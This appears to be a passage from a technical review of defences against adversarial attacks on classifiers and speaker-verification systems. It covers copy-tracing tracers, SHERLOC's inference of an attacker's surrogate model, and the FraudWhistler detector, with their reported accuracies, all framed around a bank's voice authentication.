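Tracing becomes harder as the number of copies grows, because the source has to outscore every other copy. Fang and colleagues estimated an accuracy above 96 percent for ten copies, compared with 98.0 percent for five. They assumed that the scores of the innocent copies are independent draws from one distribution. Under the same assumption, 98.0 percent for five copies implies at least 64 percent for all 90. The vendor could use such a result to decide which customer to contact first, but a third of the answers might point to an innocent customer. Even a correct answer identifies only a copy, which someone may have stolen from the customer.

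The scheme also works only if buyers cannot read the parameters. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* makes the same assumption and puts each copy in tamper-proof hardware that returns only the final answer. Anyone who extracted the parameters of one of Fang and colleagues' copies could delete the tracer and attack the shared classifier alone. Tracers therefore suit a vendor whose customers run sealed devices, and Neo is for an owner whose server has leaked everything.

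*Adaptive Attractors* (2023) distinguishes two ways a malicious buyer could attack another buyer's copy. In a replication attack, he computes the attack on his own copy and hopes it transfers. In a collusion attack, he combines information from several copies to cancel the differences between them. Two colluding buyers halved Fang and colleagues' tracing accuracy until the researchers gave each copy its own classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* suggests that a vendor can get some of this variety between copies with little extra effort by training two base models independently and deriving different customers' copies from each.

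Fang and colleagues tested their tracers on images, and phone calls would probably be harder. The tracers are sensitive to slight noise by design, and noise on a phone line could change their outputs as much as the attack did. Speaker verification also has no labels to reorder, so a tracer could instead add a small vector to each embedding, in a direction that differs between copies. The copies' embeddings would not have to match, because each bank stores voiceprints from its own copy. This approach would not work for a public model if everyone downloads the same file.

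### Training against an inferred attacker

Knowing the surrogate would also let a defender train against the attacks it produces. *SHERLOC* examines how accurate such knowledge has to be, using linear and polynomial models instead of neural networks. Given clean inputs xᵢ and the perturbations δᵢ that the attacker added to them, the method searches for the assumed model (K), capabilities (C) and objective (O) that minimise

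Σᵢ ‖ δᵢ − δ*(xᵢ; K, C, O) ‖₂

where δ* is the best perturbation for an attacker with those characteristics. Every step of the search therefore has to compute a new attack on each input.

The defender has to know the mathematical form of K, C and O, but not their values. In a second version, SHERLOC+, the defender uses more information. The defender may assume that the attacker trained his model on data like the defender's own. For C or O, the defender may know how strongly the attacker's abilities or preferences vary between directions, but not which directions those are.

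Even with this help, the method gets much worse at recovering a linear attacker's capabilities as the number of input features grows. On synthetic data, the recovery score fell from a perfect 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with 16. The method recovers more from attacks on polynomial models, with capability and objective scores all above 0.94 in synthetic tests with up to 16 features. But the attacker's model, which victim attribution tries to identify, was the hardest of the three to recover from these attacks. Its score stayed near 0.5 with 12 features, whether the method used 100 attacks or 5,000.

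The inferred attackers were still useful for defence. Choi, Ma and Alfeld, who developed the framework, trained each defending model to resist three attackers in turn: an initial guess, the inferred attacker and the true one. They then calculated

gain = (inferred − guess) / (true − guess)

from the three levels of robustness. A gain of 1 means that the inferred attacker was as useful as the true one.

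| Inferred part and defending model | Data | Largest possible improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, linear | Energy use | 0.14 in R² | 0.99–1.00 |
| Attacker's model, linear | Handwritten digits | 0.065 in probability | 0.95–0.97 |
| Attacker's model, linear | Breast cancer | 0.04 in probability | 0.89–0.99 |
| Attacker's model, polynomial | Handwritten digits | 0.03 in probability | 1.00 |
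| Attacker's objective, polynomial | Handwritten digits | 0.02–0.03 in probability | 0.72–1.05 |

R² measures how well a regression predicts, and the probabilities are those the model gives to the correct class. For the linear model on handwritten digits, the inferred attacker's model was barely closer to the truth than the initial guess, yet it provided at least 95 percent of the available benefit. For the attacker's objective, a control that received the extra information but no attacks gained only 0.15 to 0.20, so most of the benefit evidently came from the observed attacks.

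A defender who wants to train against an attacker may therefore need only a model that yields similar attacks, even if it is not the right one. If the same holds for speaker networks, confusing ResNet34 with SE-ResNet34 would make little difference to training, although it could be a serious error in court. But even knowing the true attacker improved these defences only slightly, and the table leaves out cases where it made no useful difference. The defender also needs the clean inputs, which the bank lacks. The bank could avoid attribution by training against attacks on several likely surrogates, but this would take more computation.

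### Detection without attribution

Attack detectors for speaker recognition can already work without information about the victim model. *FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that small distortions often disrupt an attack but barely affect genuine speech. It distorts a recording in several ways, runs each version through the speaker system and measures how much the results change. A one-class classifier, which needs training examples of only one kind, then decides whether the results change unusually much.

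To choose the distortions, they calculated

DS(x) = Sim(x, e) − Sim(d(x), e)

where d is a distortion, e is the enrolled voiceprint and Sim is the cosine similarity. A good distortion produces a much larger drop for attacked speech than for genuine speech. The next table gives the difference between the two drops for some of the 15 distortions they compared, first for an ordinary PGD attack and then for one that allowed for the distortion.

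| Distortion | Ordinary attack | Attack that allows for the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Compression with a codec | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Rounding of sample values | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Added echo | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| High-pass and low-pass filters | 0.18 | −0.16 |

The negative value means the adapted attack was more stable than genuine speech, so a detector based on filtering would have missed it. The final system uses the first four distortions and two others that remove short stretches of sound or parts of the spectrum.

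FraudWhistler detected attacks with 98.7 percent accuracy across five attack algorithms and averaged 96.7 percent across three speaker models. Against an attacker who knew the whole detector, accuracy fell to 84 percent in the worst case. The detector also had a reported 6.1 percent loss on genuine speech. Neither FraudWhistler nor CODA-OCC, the 2025 detector trained only on genuine speech, requires knowledge of the victim model.

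Adding a victim classifier to such a detector would do little to help the bank decide whether to block a call. The classifier could help afterwards, but only if the bank chose its inputs carefully. If 100 of 100,000 calls were attacks, and the 6.1 percent is taken as a false alarm rate, the detector would catch about 99 attacks and wrongly flag about 6,100 genuine calls. A victim classifier with no label for clean speech, like the one in the speaker experiment, would assign a model to every flagged call. Any count of the models that attackers seem to use would then mostly reflect how the classifier labels genuine calls. The bank should therefore run it only on attacks it has confirmed, for example through customer complaints.

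The bank could adapt Neo's filter to detect and attribute an attack with the same measurement. It could keep copies of popular public speaker models and check whether a caller matches the customer's voiceprint suspiciously better on one of them than on the bank's own network. That would be a sign of an attack and would also indicate the likely surrogate. The threshold would be hard to set, though. Neo's versions share an architecture and most of their training data, so genuine inputs score almost the same on all of them. Separately developed speaker models may give genuine callers different scores, and the bank would first have to measure how large those differences are.
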